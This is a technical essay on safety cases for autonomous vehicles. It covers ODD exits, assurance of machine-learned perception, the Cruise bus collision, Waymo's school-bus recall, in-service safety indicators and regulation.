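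A conscientious team could write the same case under UL 4600, whose prompts already encourage teams to consider exceptional conditions. The old clause mainly helps teams that would prefer not to consider them. A standard that keeps the words "given environment" should therefore specify that the environment includes the conditions that could force a vehicle out of its ODD.

### A cloudburst that nobody forecast

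Suppose a robotaxi's ODD allows rain of up to 10 mm an hour. Despite a dry forecast, a thunderstorm arrives and rainfall reaches 50 mm an hour within two minutes. The top claim in this part of the safety case is that heavy rain creates no unreasonable risk when it takes the car outside its ODD. The strategy is to argue from how the car detects the rain, how it responds and where it stops.

Each claim in a safety case should come with the reasons it might be false. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) uses Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that adds these reasons, called "defeaters", to the case. The team then has to rule out each defeater or accept the doubt it leaves.

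| Claim | Evidence | Possible defeater |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the car recognises rain above the limit within five seconds | Tests under artificial rain with a calibrated gauge; recordings of 300 separate storms | The rain blinds the sensor that measures it |
| Response: the car slows to 30 km/h at once and heads for a stopping place | Braking and steering tests in heavy rain; simulated storms all over the city | Worn tyres or standing water lengthen the braking distance |
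| Safe place: the car stops outside the travel lanes, away from dips that flood and from fire station exits | A survey of stopping places; drills at busy times | Parked cars or other robotaxis have filled the spaces |

The five-second limit for detection should follow from how far the car can see. On a wet road at 50 km/h, a car that reacts in half a second and brakes at 4 m/s² needs about 31 metres to stop. If it can reliably see a pedestrian only 20 metres away in heavy rain, it will hit somebody standing at that distance. At 30 km/h it needs about 13 metres. If the car is doing 50 km/h and takes five seconds to recognise the rain, it travels about 70 metres too fast to stop in time.

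The car could start slowing down earlier. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes monitoring that detects when a system is approaching its limits and restricts how it drives before normal driving becomes unsafe. For example, the car might slow to 40 km/h when rain reaches 5 mm an hour. The permitted speed then depends on the rain. The UN rules cover such links between operating conditions in the ODD part of the safety case.

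If the car detected all 300 recorded storms, the 95% upper limit on its miss rate would be about 1%, by the same calculation as for miles without a death. The recordings must come from different storms. Detection of one storm by 1,500 cars is much weaker evidence than 1,500 separate successes, because the cars have the same sensors and met much the same rain. The team also needs to count false alarms, since spray from a lorry can look like rain and a needless stop may block somebody. If the detector is machine-learned, its test results will need further support.

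The evidence for the response must come from heavy rain too. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) points out that a system leaves its ODD when it reaches the border. The car therefore has to carry out the whole manoeuvre in conditions its normal driving was not designed for. A thousand successful stops on a dry track would be little evidence that it can change lanes when its sensors can barely detect the markings.

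Stopping does not necessarily make the car safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain* cites Stolte and colleagues, who do not count a minimal risk condition as a *safe state* if its risk exceeds the accepted threshold. A car stopped at the kerb of a quiet street is probably in a safe state, but one stopped in an underpass that is filling with water is not.

To support the claim about a safe place, the team might survey the city and find that a suitable space lies within 300 metres of 98% of points on its routes. At 30 km/h, the car would reach one within 36 seconds. For the other 2%, mostly bridges and tunnels, the team could keep cars away whenever thunderstorms are possible, even if the forecast is dry. *Minimal Risk Condition for Safety Assurance* also recommends a hierarchy of stopped states. A car might first look for a kerbside space, then try a side street and, only if both fail,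 stop in a lane with its hazard lights on.

These percentages are less reassuring for a fleet, because the storm reaches many cars within minutes. If 1,500 cars are on the road, a 1% miss rate means 15 keep driving too fast. Another 30 have no suitable space nearby, even before other cars take spaces. The survey therefore has to count how many cars each street can hold, and the team should simulate the whole fleet stopping at once.

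The maker also has to decide what counts as a successful stop. Loba and colleagues suggest measuring how often a manoeuvre, once triggered, achieves a minimal risk condition. By that measure, a car that stops in the travel lane of a bridge counts as a success. SAE notes in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) that the UN rules don't require a report when a car reaches a minimal risk condition in an unsafe place, and don't define an unsafe place. If all 30 cars stopped in traffic lanes with their parking brakes on, the maker could record 30 successes unless its safety case defined where a car may stop.

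## Arguing that a machine-learned component is safe enough

The car in the cloudburst needs software that recognises heavy rain so it can slow down in time, and recognises pedestrians so it can stop for them. Engineers usually use neural networks trained on recorded examples for this. Passing a test proves less about a neural network than about ordinary code, so the safety case also needs claims about how engineers built the network.

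### Why tracing requirements to code no longer works

For ordinary software, engineers write requirements, programmers write code to meet them, and testers check that the code meets each requirement. Suppose a car must brake when an obstacle is closer than 30 metres. A reviewer can find the line of code that contains the number 30, and a tester can try 29 and 31 metres. The tester doesn't need to try 17 metres as well, because the reviewer can see that the code treats 17 like 29.

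A trained network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers set during training, and a correct answer for one input does not guarantee a correct answer for a similar one. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes a hypothetical network that predicts a car's stopping distance from temperature, humidity and rain. The network's predictions are safe at all but three isolated points on a grid of test values.

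The requirements are also hard to specify. Nobody can write down everything that makes a shape in an image a pedestrian, so developers define it with labelled pictures instead. Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from the component and what they manage to specify. Leaving the definition to the data saves work, but it is least reliable for rare dangers, which hardly appear in the data. When a network fails a test, developers also can't find and correct a faulty line of code, so they have to retrain the network, perhaps with more pictures.

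### York's method, stage by stage

Hawkins and colleagues at the University of York designed AMLAS to substitute for the trace from requirement to code that machine-learned components lack. A development team using AMLAS argues that the requirements reflect the hazards, that the data reflect the requirements, that independent tests confirm the model meets the requirements, and that it still meets them inside the vehicle. Each of the six stages adds a branch to the safety case, and a failure at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one.

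In the first stage, scoping, the team uses the vehicle's hazard analysis to decide what the component must achieve, without yet mentioning networks or accuracy. For example, it must identify pedestrians on or close to a crossing, and locate them correctly, from 50 metres away. If a sensor that uses no machine learning also covers the crossing, the team can demand less of the component. AMLAS assumes that the vehicle-level requirements are correct, so the vehicle's safety case has to show that they are.

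In the second stage, the team turns this into *performance* and *robustness* requirements for the network. Performance might mean identifying people with at least 93% accuracy and placing them within five pixels of their true position. Robustness might mean doing so in any expected light and for any pose. A single accuracy figure can mislead because it counts all errors equally, though reading a 40 mph sign as 70 is far more dangerous than reading it as 30. A network could also reach 93% while never detecting 7% of people.

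The third stage covers the data, which must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Relevant pictures come from cameras mounted roughly where the car's will be. Completeness is harder because 43 kinds of road sign, seven times of day, seven kinds of weather and eight degrees of obstruction make 16,856 combinations, and the team has to explain why any missing ones do not matter. Accuracy includes the labels, such as where to mark the position of a half-hidden pedestrian. Balance means having enough examples of the less common cases. The team may simulate pictures that are impractical to collect, such as a child running in front of a fast car, and justify relying on the simulation.

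Developers then train several candidate networks and test them on pictures kept out of training. These tests should expose *overfitting*, where a network has learned the quirks of its training pictures and does badly on new ones. If one candidate is better at detecting cyclists and another at detecting pedestrians, the developers must record which they chose and why.

In the fifth stage, verification, people independent of the developers try to make the chosen network fail on pictures the developers have never seen. They look for difficult combinations, such as fog and ice with an oncoming car on the wrong side of the road. The testers keep these pictures secret because developers who saw one that the network got wrong could train the network to handle it without fixing the general weakness. Mathematical proofs can supplement the tests, but a proof that tiny changes to the pixels cannot change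 the network's answer for one picture gives little assurance about the same scene in rain.

In the last stage, deployment, the team tests the network inside the vehicle, monitors the assumptions behind it and designs the vehicle to tolerate the network's likely errors. In one example from Hawkins and colleagues, a pedestrian detector is meant only for daylight, so the car gives control back to the driver when the light fades. A robotaxi has no driver to take over, so it would need to stop safely instead.

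*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to a pedestrian emergency braking system, which shows that a team can complete the method for at least one component, though larger systems may be harder. According to *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles*, people have to fill in AMLAS's templates by hand, which may not scale to many learned components, and the method concentrates on assurance during development. AMLAS also doesn't make clear how the argument for the component fits into the safety case for the whole vehicle.

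### What ISO/PAS 8800 adds

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), known as ISO/PAS 8800, covers many of the same topics as AMLAS but fits them into the existing car standards. It adapts ISO 26262 to malfunctions of an AI system and ISO 21448 to its functional insufficiencies. It adds a model of how AI errors arise, a method for deriving requirements, and a life cycle that continues after release. Under this life cycle, engineers treat a dataset much like a physical part, with its own requirements, design, safety analysis, tests and maintenance.

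ISO/PAS 8800 also applies to some learned software outside the scope of ISO 21448, which covers functions that depend on awareness of the surroundings. ISO gives the example of an engine controller that uses AI to optimise its performance. *AI Safety Assurance in Electric Vehicles* (2025) describes software that estimates the charge left in a battery. This software has no complex sensors, so the analysis needs only ISO 26262 and ISO/PAS 8800.

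ISO/PAS 8800 does not specify how good a network must be. ISO explains that uses of AI vary too widely, and the technology changes too fast, for detailed requirements that would ensure an acceptably low risk. The document also leaves hazard analysis to the vehicle-level standards. Werling and colleagues object that it assumes somebody has already broken down the vehicle's risk limit into error rates for the component, and that the older standards do not provide this breakdown for cars that drive themselves in traffic. In BMW's example of a car stopped across the lane, engineers had to work out for themselves the limit of one failure in two million encounters.

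A learned component can also fall outside this scrutiny. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, describe a feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the feature may switch on where the driver still needs to steer. Under ISO 26262, they assign this event no integrity level because the driver remains responsible. Under ISO 21448, they rate the same event S2 for severity and C2 for controllability, high enough to require a closer look at the remaining risk. A team should therefore not use integrity levels to decide which learned components need an argument.

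### Searching for scenarios nobody has listed

ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. A pedestrian in a yellow coat that the detector cannot recognise is at first an unknown hazardous scenario. Once a track test or a near miss reveals it, the team can train the detector on pictures of yellow coats or add another sensor, and test until the scenario is no longer hazardous.

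Engineers can do some of the search on paper. Abbaspour and colleagues work backwards from a hazard through a tree of causes, and link each root cause to a class of scenarios with its own test target. The rest of the search requires driving, on roads or in simulation. Wagner and Carlan (2024), in *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework*, suggest using perception failure rates as an early indicator of triggering conditions. For example, if a camera misses cyclists more often around 5 p.m., low sun may be the trigger, and engineers can find this out before anyone is hurt.

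Koopman and Widen point out that ISO 21448 depends on engineers being able to make the specification complete enough before release. A grid of conditions cannot show that the specification is complete enough, because it contains only the conditions somebody thought of. The 16,856 combinations for road signs include snow and late evening, but not a sticker on the sign. Driving among randomly chosen people and places can reveal missing conditions, though it is slow to reveal rare ones.

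### A detector that misses 1% of frames

Suppose a car's camera takes 20 frames a second, and the detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames. Suppose also that the car brakes too late if the detector misses the same person in ten frames in a row. Ten frames take half a second, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about seven metres.

If a detector misses a pedestrian in 1% of frames and each miss is independent of the last, the chance of ten misses in a row is 0.01¹⁰, or 10⁻²⁰. A fleet that encounters a billion pedestrians a year would have about one such failure every 100 billion years. But if one pedestrian in 1,000 wears clothing that the detector always misses, the same fleet would have at least a million failures a year. The detector's overall miss rate could still be 1% if it missed everyone else in 0.9% of frames.

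To tell the two cases apart, a team could film 3,000 randomly chosen pedestrians for 100 frames each.

| Result of the test | Independent misses | One pedestrian in 1,000 always missed |
|---|---|---|
| Frames missed, out of 300,000 | About 3,000 | About 3,000 |
| Chance of a miss straight after a miss | 1% | About 11% |
| Longest run of misses | Two or three frames | Probably 100 frames |
| Pedestrians missed in every frame | None | About three |

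A team is most likely to report the overall miss rate, which is the only result that does not distinguish the two detectors. The number of people filmed matters more than the number of frames. If the team filmed only 30 pedestrians for 10,000 frames each, it would have the same amount of video but a 97% chance of including nobody in the problem clothing.

Combining results from several frames does not correct errors that recur in every frame. Hawkins and colleagues suggest that a detector with an accuracy target of 80% can compensate for mistakes in single frames by taking the majority result over several. If errors were independent, a vote over 11 frames would cut the error rate from 20% to about 1.2%. But if the errors are all people whom the detector never detects, the rate stays at 20%.

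Random filming also becomes impractical when the limit is strict. To support a limit of one failed encounter in two million with 95% confidence, the team would need about six million different pedestrians and no failures. It needs far fewer tests once it knows about the clothing. Suppose the team adds a lidar, which measures shapes with laser light, and tests it in 6,000 varied encounters with people dressed this way. If the lidar misses nobody, its miss rate for them is probably below one in 2,000. Since one pedestrian in 1,000 dresses this way, the two sensors together would miss fewer than one in two million people because of this clothing. These tests would not rule out a different, undiscovered coat that both sensors miss.

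### The collision with an articulated bus

On 23 March 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of an articulated city bus, which has two sections connected by a flexible joint. Koopman and Widen write that the software tracked the front section and ignored the rear one. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023) describes a subtler error, in which the car detected both sections as the bus pulled out of a stop, but the rear section then hid the front one. The software kept predicting that the hidden front section was moving forward and that the rear would follow it, so the car braked too late when the bus slowed.

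The car hit the bus at about 10 mph, damaging the car's front fender but injuring nobody, according to Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls*. Cruise changed the software within two days and recalled the earlier versions, which had been running in 300 vehicles. Cruise did not say in either account whether the faulty prediction came from a learned component or from hand-written rules.

This software would probably have passed a frame-by-frame detection test, because the car had detected the rear of the bus. The error was in how the software used that information. It persisted from one frame to the next, so more frames did not correct it, and a majority vote across frames would not have either.

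The danger also arose only in a particular sequence: the car had to detect both sections of the bus, then the rear had to hide the front completely, and within a few seconds the bus had to slow down close to the car. A test set with thousands of pictures of articulated buses could easily omit that sequence. Engineers could have looked for it in simulation by varying when the front disappears and when the bus brakes. They could also have compared the predicted position of the rear with its measured position, and made the car slow down if the two differed.

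Cruise argued that the problem was exceptionally rare. Its cars met such buses every day and had driven over a million driverless miles without another collision of this kind. But the fault had entered the software with a release on 12 January, ten weeks before the crash, so miles driven before that release are not evidence of how rare it was. Cruise's simulations support its claim better, because similar crashes were extremely unlikely in them even under very similar conditions.

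The software's assumption was reasonable, since a bus still exists when something hides it. Hawkins and colleagues recommend similar reasoning for pedestrians, so that a car keeps track of somebody who disappears from view for a few frames. A safety case that relies on such an assumption also needs tests in which the hidden object does something unexpected.

### Driving models that take instructions

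Some newer research systems replace most of the separate components with a *vision-language-action model*, which turns camera images and written or spoken instructions into driving actions, often with an explanation in words. *VLM-CASE* (2026) describes one such model, EMMA, which turns camera input directly into a planned path. A model like this may have no separate pedestrian detector whose misses a team could count, so the team has to test how the whole car drives. The paper finds no built-in safety guarantee in any of the language-based driving designs it reviews.

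These models also make errors of their own. According to *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), they may detect objects that are not there or misread traffic, and so brake unnecessarily or miss a pedestrian. A passenger can add a hazard by asking for something dangerous.

Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems*, focus on that last hazard. They built part of a safety case for SimLingo, a model that drives with a camera in the CARLA simulator. Their top claim is that SimLingo is safe enough to use. To support it, they developed two reusable patterns, one for arguing that the model rejects dangerous instructions and the other for arguing that it accepts safe ones. They divided each claim by situation, such as changing lanes, overtaking or reversing. Ordinary hazard analysis covers only what can go wrong, so they extended it to list what should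 happen when the model obeys a safe instruction.

The patterns are a useful start because whether an instruction is safe depends on the surroundings. "Reverse" is harmless in an empty car park but can kill a child behind the car, so the model must detect the child to reject the instruction. If it cannot recognise the child's clothing, the model may pass every test of obedience and still reverse. The claim about instructions therefore needs the same evidence on correlated misses as a claim about any other pedestrian detector.

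The case lacks that evidence and has many other gaps. All the testing takes place in a simulator, so the results cannot show how the model performs with a dirty lens or real glare. Yu and colleagues leave several topics to future work: ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions, conflicts between the model's visual input and its instructions, the handling of uncertainty, and tests on other models. In their procedure, a team also builds the argument first and then searches the system's existing documents for evidence to support each claim. The team needs to be willing to leave a claim unsupported and run new tests.

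One reason given for accepting safe instructions is that SimLingo would otherwise collect too many penalty points before reaching its destination. That makes sense for a simulator score but is a weak basis for a safety claim. A better reason would be that a passenger may have noticed a danger the car has missed, so the car should stop when told to.

### Whether learned components need a new definition

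The groups that have worked most directly on this problem have kept the old definitions. Hawkins and colleagues use the familiar wording, which refers to a given application and environment, and ISO still aims at the absence of unreasonable risk. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* that AI breaks the logic of traditional safety cases, but they also define a safety case in the usual way and change only the kinds of claim, argument and evidence it contains.

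Lee and colleagues give three main reasons why traditional logic is insufficient: developers discover some of a model's abilities only after training, evaluators often lack a true answer to compare its output with, and an outside supplier may change the model without notice. None of these is a serious problem for a frozen pedestrian detector. It has one narrow task, evaluators can check its output against whether a person was in the road, and the car maker decides when to update it. The reasons apply better to a driving model built on another company's language model, but the car maker can avoid the third by keeping a fixed copy.

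ISO 26262's definition of a malfunction is somewhat hard to apply to learned software because it depends on the design intent. Missing a pedestrian in a yellow coat is a malfunction if the intent is to detect every pedestrian. If the intent is 93% accuracy, the same miss is within specification, and only ISO 21448 covers it. The team's wording of the intent therefore determines which standard applies, but ISO/PAS 8800 extends both, so the miss should receive attention either way.

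A broader definition of safety would change very little for the detector that always misses one pedestrian in 1,000. The failure injures people, which counts as harm under every definition, and the team would have found it by counting people instead of frames. Koopman and Widen's definition would help more if those pedestrians were all wheelchair users, because it covers patterns of losses. However, a separate limit for each group would also catch the problem.

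The old definition falls short when a passenger tells the car not to stop at an empty junction, but this is the same problem as rolling stops and does not depend on machine learning.

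## Keeping the safety case valid after release

A safety case that is sound at release can be wrong a few months later. UL 4600 addresses this with *safety performance indicators*, measurements that are each tied to a claim in the safety case and show in service whether that claim still holds.

A statistic is much less useful if it isn't tied to a claim. The California DMV used to make companies report every time a test driver switched off autonomous mode, even as a precaution. It has dropped that requirement because the counts gave no meaningful insight into safety.

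### One indicator worked through

American drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. Suppose a robotaxi's safety case claims at most one illegal pass per 100,000 encounters with such buses, and the team reviews the count after every 50,000 encounters. At one review, the count is three.

At the claimed rate, the cars would make an average of 0.5 illegal passes per review period. If passes are independent, the chance of none is e^(−0.5), or 61%, the chance of one is 30%, and the chance of two is 7.6%. The chance of three or more is only 1.4%, so the team should withdraw the claim if it records that many in one period.

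The team has to choose the threshold before it sees the count. The table shows how likely the cars are to reach each of three possible thresholds in one review period.

| True rate per 100,000 encounters | One or more passes | Two or more | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, as claimed | 39% | 9% | 1.4% |
| 5 | 92% | 71% | 46% |
| 10 | 99% | 96% | 88% |

With a threshold of three, a release five times as bad as claimed would get through a review more often than not. A threshold of two would catch more bad releases, but it would also raise a false alarm in about one review in eleven. Engineers could study the video after one pass, look for a common cause after two and withdraw the claim after three. The team should write these responses down in advance, because somebody will always be able to argue that the latest alarm is false. A maker with 200 indicators like this one would get about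 three false alarms per round of reviews even if every claim were true.

Recording no passes in 50,000 encounters proves little, because the 95% upper limit on the rate is still six per 100,000, by the same calculation as for miles without a death. The cars would need 300,000 encounters without a pass to support the claim.

Counting these events is also difficult because a car that doesn't recognise a stopped school bus will log neither the encounter nor the violation. The team therefore needs a source outside the car's software, such as the cameras that many school buses carry or staff who check samples of recorded video.

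### Waymo and the school buses

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo robotaxi slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on before the bus retracted its stop arm. This was the first known case of a fault that Waymo describes in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars already had a feature to keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. As a result, the software sometimes calculated that a car waiting for a school bus was in the way and moved the car.

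NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October, after a media report that a Waymo car had driven round a stopped school bus in Atlanta, close to students getting off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) rates the likelihood of earlier incidents as high, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. Waymo's engineers found the fault that month while studying a rise in such passes. On 30 October, a company committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next regular release. The fix reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November.

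The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile recorded 19 violations between 19 August and 14 November, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles*. In a letter of 20 November, it told Waymo that five of them had happened in November, after software updates. It asked the company to stop operating around schools at pick-up and drop-off times, but Waymo refused, according to Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026). Waymo finished installing the fix three days after the last of those five violations, so they don't show that it failed.

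On 24 November, NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had stopped operating at those times and whether it would file a recall (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo filed one on 10 December, covering 3,067 vehicles. The company knew of 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions.

The violations continued, and by mid-January 2026 the Austin district had counted 24, according to School Transportation News. One of these later cases had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January, an empty Waymo car stopped correctly for a bus that was picking up students. According to the preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended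 stop arms.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a second inquiry to determine whether the recall had worked. Most of the incidents it had identified took place after 17 November 2025, by which time every affected car had the fix. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when the cars would have met few school buses. The inquiry has not yet reached a conclusion.

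The invented indicator would have failed badly here. Waymo said in January that its cars handled "thousands" of school-bus encounters a week. Even 10,000 a week would mean only about 90,000 encounters between mid-September and 17 November, so twelve citations is a rate of about 13 per 100,000. The true rate was probably higher, because some encounters must have involved moving buses and some violations may not have led to a citation.

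The indicator could also have given an early warning. The first citation dates from 25 September, three days after the first known pass. By then, the cars had driven with the new release for about ten days and met perhaps 15,000 buses. At one pass per 100,000 encounters, the chance of two or more passes by that date is about 1%. Waymo decided on its fix five weeks later. It may not have known about the citation at first, since Austin, for example, sends its notices by post, and late reports would also delay the indicator.

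No outsider can do this calculation properly without knowing how many stopped buses the cars encountered. In *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for every car.

### Finding the claims that a change affects

*Change-impact analysis* means tracing a change through the safety case to every claim that depends on it. A team could easily miss one, as the August release shows. Waymo had changed how its software predicted what other road users would do, but had not changed the feature that kept cars out of the way of buses. A team that listed only the claims about the code it had edited would have rechecked how well the software predicts cyclists and merging cars. It would have found the claim about school buses only if the safety case recorded that the older feature used those predictions.

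Because such records are never complete, it is sensible to retest important claims at every release, whether or not the analysis connects them to the change. Suppose a maker has recordings of 20,000 encounters with stopped buses and runs each new release through all of them. A release that fails 13 times per 100,000 encounters would have a 93% chance of failing at least once in this test. Replays can mislead when other road users would have reacted to the car, but this is less likely with a stopped bus because it mostly stays still.

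After a fix, the team has to argue the claim again from the beginning. The claim that a car stays put until the stop arm retracts depends on at least three narrower claims: the software recognises the signals, it does not rank keeping out of the way above staying still, and remote assistants do not tell the car to go. Waymo's recall dealt mainly with the ranking, although the new release also included other improvements around school buses. The car in the January case had stopped, and it passed the bus because of the assistant's answer. To support the claim about assistants, the team could test them on 3,000 recorded scenes with known answers. If they made no mistakes, their error rate would probably be below one in 1,000. The team could also change the design so that no assistant can overrule a stop arm that the car has detected.

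Changes to the fleet or its surroundings can invalidate a safety claim even if the software stays the same. Twenty remote assistants may be enough for 500 cars but far too few for 3,000. In Austin, the school year began on 19 August, one day before the date of the faulty release. Summer driving records would have contained few stopped school buses, so a maker relying on recent miles would have had little evidence of how its cars handled a situation they were about to meet every morning. A safety case should list such changes, including new traffic laws and road layouts, as reasons for a review.

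### Restricting the cars

If a claim has failed and the team has nothing to replace it, the cars should not drive where their safety depends on it. The maker can go back to the previous release, though this also brings back any problems the new one had fixed. It can also temporarily keep the cars away from the danger.

Waymo has restricted where or when its cars drive while it fixed other faults. In one recall, its cars could slow down and then drive into standing water on higher-speed roads. According to NHTSA, the company tightened its weather limits while it worked on a remedy. In another, cars could enter closed construction zones on freeways, and NHTSA says Waymo restricted freeway driving in the meantime. Keeping cars away from schools for a few hours a day seems no harder than either of these restrictions.

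Waymo argued in its defence that its cars did better around school buses than human drivers. Its Safety Board looked at how often people pass buses illegally before deciding on the recall. If riders had switched to human-driven cars, illegal passes might have increased. The January case partly supports this, because five other vehicles passed the same bus. That argument could justify continuing to operate under positive risk balance, but not under a constraint to obey traffic law.

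Pickford, a district police official, said in The Texas Tribune (2026) that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning". He gave no figures, but he has a point about responsibility, because 19 violations by one fleet come from a single driver that was allowed to keep driving, not from 19 people who each lapsed once.

### Safety cases that update themselves

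Much of this cycle is clerical work that a computer could do. Ewen Denney, Ganesh Pai and Ibrahim Habli proposed partly automating it in *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-life Safety Assurance* (2015). Engineers would identify what the safety argument leaves uncertain, monitor it in service, analyse the results and respond. They would store the argument in a form that software can edit, along with rules for what to do when certain conditions are met. For example, if part of the argument assumes a limit on air traffic density and traffic exceeds that limit, a rule removes the parts that relied on it. Other rules can assign an engineer to re-examine the evidence.

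A rule might mark the school bus claim and every claim above it as unsupported once vehicles have passed school buses three times in 50,000 encounters, and alert the person who can restrict the fleet. Nobody would have to remember where a long document mentions school buses.

The 2015 paper only set out a research programme. Radu Calinescu, Danny Weyns and colleagues went further in *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2018), with prototypes for an underwater survey vehicle and a currency-trading service. When a sensor on the underwater vehicle degrades, its software uses a mathematical model to check the available combinations of sensors and speed. It picks one that meets the requirements and adds the result to the assurance case. If none does, the vehicle stops. The prototypes adapted as intended in experiments, but the software chose between settings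 that engineers had already modelled, which is much easier than judging a retrained network.

Lee and colleagues offer a reusable safety-case pattern for AI systems that change often. It links claims to live measurements, and each round of design or testing updates the safety case. They also propose a registry where auditors could compare versions. Their case study is an AI system that evaluates bids for government contracts. This study can't show whether the pattern would work for a fleet of cars. No car maker appears to have published evidence that a dynamic safety case caught a fault that its staff would have missed.

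Software can withdraw a claim when a count passes a threshold, but somebody first has to realise that the claim depends on a remote assistant's answer, and better tools won't remove that need. The safety case could also look valid because the software keeps replacing old test results with new ones, even though nobody is checking whether the tests still resemble real road conditions.

### Cars that change themselves

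All of this assumes that software stays the same between releases. If a car learns in operation, the safety case has to cover versions of its software that don't exist yet. The only way to do that is to approve limits in advance and argue that the car is acceptable anywhere within them.

Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Active Learning Enables Continual Improvement in Autonomous Driving*, describe a system called SAGE that keeps learning after its initial training. A learned model predicts the probability *c* of a collision or traffic violation in the next moments, and gives a score *u* for its own uncertainty. SAGE combines them into a signal the researchers call "fear":

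F = β*c* + (1 − β)*u*

where β, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of each part. If F exceeds a threshold, an expert takes over, who may be a person or another program. SAGE then learns from how the expert drove. The threshold falls when the model's recent predictions have been poor. For example, with β at 0.5, a 20% chance of a violation and an uncertainty of 0.4, F is 0.3. If the threshold can range from 0.2 to 0.6, SAGE would drive on in a familiar place and hand over in a very unfamiliar one.

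Hu and colleagues report fewer safety violations with SAGE, without much loss of performance. They tested it in simulated traffic, on scenarios from Waymo's driving logs and on a mobile robot, but not in a car on public roads.

One reason to approve limits in advance is that cars could then correct faults sooner. Waymo's cars had the school-bus fault for about two months, and a car that had learned from its first mistake might not have repeated it. Some limits are also easy to check. Suppose a car may adjust where it starts braking for a stopped bus, between 60 and 100 metres away, while separate, frozen software keeps it from moving while the bus's stop arm is out. The team can test both ends of the range and several points between them, then approve the whole range, much as engineers do for an engine controller that relearns its throttle position.

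Keeping the safety case valid gets much harder when the car relearns what a school bus looks like. Limits on the network's millions of parameters barely constrain its behaviour, since a small change to many of them can alter what it recognises. A limit on behaviour, such as never passing an extended stop arm, works only if a separate component in the car can recognise the arm, and that component must not itself be updated. SAGE doesn't provide such a limit. Its threshold depends on a learned model, and its training restricts only the average level of fear, which still allows moments of great danger.

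A car can also learn the wrong behavior from an expert. In January, the remote assistant was the expert and gave a wrong answer. A system that learned from such answers might have become more likely to pass school buses.

Letting each car learn separately also divides the evidence. If 3,000 identical cars have 50,000 encounters with stopped buses, the team can detect a rate well above the claimed one. If each car has changed in its own way, each version has only about 17 encounters, too few for any indicator to detect anything. The maker could let the cars share what they learn, but if it tests the result before sending it to all of them, that is an ordinary release.

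Approving changes in advance therefore seems defensible for a few adjustable values, if they are backed by a check that does not change. For the software that recognises buses and people, testing each release is slower but gives the maker evidence it can use.

### What California and the UN require after release

California's rules take it for granted that updates come from the maker. California DMV's *Order to Adopt* lists the changes for which a permit holder must get approval before putting them on the road:

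- a different level of automation
- a new type of road
- a top speed more than 15 mph higher
- a new area
- the removal of a restriction, such as one on fog
- a new make or model of vehicle
- different days or hours of operation.

The manufacturer must describe an updated safety case and, for most light vehicles, complete at least 25,000 test miles across the intended operational design domain (ODD).

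New software is not on the list, so a release like Waymo's in August 2025, which changed the car's predictions but not where or when it drove, would not need approval. There is a good reason for this, since reviewing every release would delay urgent fixes. But it means the state relies on the maker's own change-impact analysis for the kind of change that caused the school-bus fault.

The department instead watches for problems afterwards. Makers must send it their crash reports on the federal timetable, and any defect report on the day they file it with NHTSA. They report miles driven and immobilised vehicles every quarter. Since July 2026, police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car appears to break a traffic law. The maker must send the notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it as a priority because of danger to others. The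 department could learn within days that a car had illegally passed a stopped bus. It would not know how many stopped buses the cars had met, but it can ask for that number, details of similar incidents and the software version involved.

The department can then restrict the permit without suspending it, for instance by cutting the number of cars, the area or the hours, or by requiring a test driver on board. The Austin school district asked Waymo for this kind of limit on hours but had no power to impose it. In California, the restriction would stay until the maker showed with data that it had dealt with the problem. The department can also immediately suspend vehicles under an open federal recall of their driving system. That power might not have helped with the school buses, because Waymo had updated every car before it filed the recall.

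The draft UN regulation requires manufacturers to collect data from their cars on the road, use the data to check that the safety case still holds, and report safety-relevant occurrences to the authorities. Software changes also fall under an older rule, UN Regulation No. 156, which requires manufacturers to assess before each update whether it affects any approved system. Unlike California's list, this requirement covers changes to the car's predictions, though the manufacturer makes the first assessment itself.

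The new duties may not start everywhere at once. The treaty terms quoted in the United Nations notification allow a country to accept the regulation but declare that it will not apply the regulation from the date of entry into force.

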